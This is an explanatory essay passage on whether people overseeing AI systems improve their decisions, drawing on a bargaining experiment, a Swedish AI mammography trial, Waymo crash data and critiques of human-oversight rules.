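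The objection is a good reason not to conclude that people can never improve on a better machine. It gives less reason for optimism about ordinary workplaces, where people often get no feedback or get it on only one kind of decision. A loan officer who overrides the machine to grant a loan will eventually learn whether the borrower repays, but if she overrides it to refuse one, she never finds out whether she was right. To help her improve, the bank could grant a small random sample of the loans she would refuse and show her whether the borrowers repaid.

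### Preferring an adviser to a delegate

People may prefer to stay involved in a decision even when they would gain more by leaving it to a machine. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players didn't know what the chips were worth to the others. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined.

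Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also act without the AI on any turn. When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI help.

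In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this share by about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for the adviser and less than 3 for the coach. Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect on group gains (*p* = 0.033), and that effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10).

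Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". Players asked the adviser for a proposal on only 55% of their turns. They changed 29% of its proposals, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. After hearing from the coach, fewer than a third revised their offer. Swaps made with the adviser's help created about a fifth more value than those people devised alone, so many players were filtering out good proposals.

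This explains only part of the delegate's advantage. The adviser games had about as many successful AI proposals as the delegate games, and those proposals were nearly as valuable. Most of the difference came from swaps that players proposed themselves, which were better when a delegate was available. Perhaps players learned from the delegate's bold offers. Or the best bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the only alternative was to hand over the move, a possibility Zhu and colleagues also raise.

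The game was also very stylised. Strangers traded for nine turns, could not talk freely and would never meet again. A player who shrinks an offer so that it looks fair loses chips, but a manager who does the same with a colleague may keep goodwill worth more than the trade. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the model took about 10 of them, which left less time to consider advice. No one told the players that the AI bargained better than most people, so their preference for the adviser does not show that they would knowingly have accepted worse results to keep control.

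Some surely would have, as the experiments on the control premium suggest, and that is reasonable if the loss is their own. In this game, though, a timid offer also hurt the other two players, and a doctor who overrides good advice because she likes to be in charge harms her patients. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the delegate acts unless the user vetoes the move within a short time. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it would work only if users did not feel obliged to check every move.

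### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest real-world evidence for keeping people involved comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, an AI system decided whether each X-ray needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

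Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. Both groups gave false alarms to about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer. The AI group had fewer cancers found between screenings, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the difference may be due to chance. A cancer charity and public bodies paid for the trial, and the researchers list no commercial funding.

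This is excellent evidence that AI improves screening by radiologists, but it can't show synergy, because the AI system didn't decide alone in any group. The system also partly replaced radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, because the system took over much of the second reader's job. Cancer was more likely to be found in that group, even though fewer people looked at each woman's X-rays on average.

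### Driverless cars in America

The strongest evidence for letting machines decide alone comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that, according to the company, its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo's website gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of roughly 1,020.

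Waymo produced these figures itself, and it raised the estimate for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found a similar result in an outside check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. However, the institute relied on Waymo for the number of miles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the cars often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. This may exaggerate the fall in injuries, but it can explain little of the 68%, which includes crashes that hurt nobody.

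All these figures compare a machine with a person, so we cannot tell from them whether a driverless car with an attentive supervisor would be safer still. But attentive supervisors are hard to find. IIHS points out that in ordinary cars with partial automation, drivers' attention flags because supervising is monotonous, and many drivers trust the system too much. Waymo's cars also have some human help. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, notes that remote staff can step in when a car has a problem. This is closer to a division of labour, in which the machine drives and people help with the exceptions.

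Both sets of figures cover city streets but not freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three entered a stretch closed for construction and another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents had led to a pause in May, but the changes Waymo made afterwards did not solve the problem. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The cars can be much safer than people on city streets and still fail at roadworks that most drivers would handle easily, so the case for a human driver may depend on the road.

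### Whether a human check gives false assurance

Lawmakers often require a person to oversee an AI system without asking whether the person can improve its decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes, for example, that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such rules have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Second, requiring them to do so makes governments feel safer about adopting algorithms than they should, and lets vendors and policymakers escape some of the blame for the harm the algorithms cause.

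Suppose a city is considering a program that picks out families for child-protection visits. Councillors worry about mistakes, and the vendor assures them that a caseworker will approve every visit. The council buys the program only because of this assurance, but the caseworker has four minutes for each file and almost never disagrees with the program. When the program sends inspectors to the wrong family, she may become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent.

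*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli et al., 2019) explains why good systems can be especially hard to oversee. People who watch a reliable machine tend to become complacent, rely on it too much or lose the confidence to contradict it, a problem closely related to automation bias. The paper concludes that, except in special circumstances, nobody should use such a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people at the task. This contradicts the common view that a mediocre system is acceptable because a person will catch its mistakes. A system that is right 95% of the time may be reliable enough that its overseer stops checking it, even though it makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions.

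These arguments are persuasive against treating a human check as a substitute for a good system, but they do not show that removing the check is safe, because removing the caseworker does not fix a bad program. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) accepts that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful results and should not be used to deflect accountability. It holds, however, that oversight can work if it is carefully designed around the limits of both the machine and the person.

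### Rare failures, appeals and changed circumstances

Defenders of human oversight can reply that average accuracy is the wrong test, because people are there for the unusual cases. If one disaster is as bad as 99 needless interventions, overrides are justified even if only one in a hundred prevents a disaster. An overseer could therefore lower average accuracy a little and still be well worth employing.

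The arithmetic in this reply is sound, but the reply assumes that she will notice the rare failure, which Zerilli and colleagues doubt. Loss of skill makes that assumption even weaker. Whether she notices in time depends largely on how visible the failure is and how long she has to act. A pharmacist who sees a tenfold overdose on a printed label has several minutes to call the doctor, while someone half-watching a car drive itself towards a closed lane at 100 kilometres an hour has a few seconds.

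People also need someone to hear their objections. The parents who know about the motorway are entitled to have somebody listen and change the nursery ranking. This is a reason to keep people involved in decisions even if they are less accurate than the machine on the information it has.

Appeals can also make a human check more accurate, because people who have suffered a mistake are more likely to object than people who have not. An office might use a machine with the same record as the bank's, wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, to rule on benefit claims. If 120 claimants appealed and the machine was wrong about 72 of them, an official who simply reversed every appealed ruling would raise the number of right answers from 900 to 924. A conscientious official would do better. However, appeals cannot be the only check, because some people who have suffered a mistake do not notice it or do not dare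 to complain, and hardly anyone appeals against a benefit they should not have received.

Finally, a machine can become less accurate when circumstances change. The bank's machine may have learned to detect fraud before customers began to let AI agents shop for them. Purchases from six different shops at four in the morning used to suggest a thief, but now they may only mean that a customer's agent is buying groceries. If the machine's score falls from 900 to 700, the employee, who scores 800, becomes the better of the two, and most of her overrides may correct real errors. If the bank had dismissed her, it would have lost the person who was most likely to notice the change and who could take over.

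This is a strong reason to keep people who can still make the decision, but it does not require them to approve every payment. They could decide a few hundred cases a month without seeing the machine's answers, which would keep them in practice and show when the machine was getting worse. They could spend the rest of their time on appeals, where they are more likely to do some good.

The best arrangement will vary from one use to another, and employers can measure which one works. The Parliament Magazine published a proposal to test, for each high-risk use of AI, whether people can use good advice and ignore or correct bad advice. The bank could begin by counting how many of last year's overrides corrected real errors. If the share is too low, even after allowing for the cost of the frauds, the bank would do better to let the machine's answers stand and give the employee other work.
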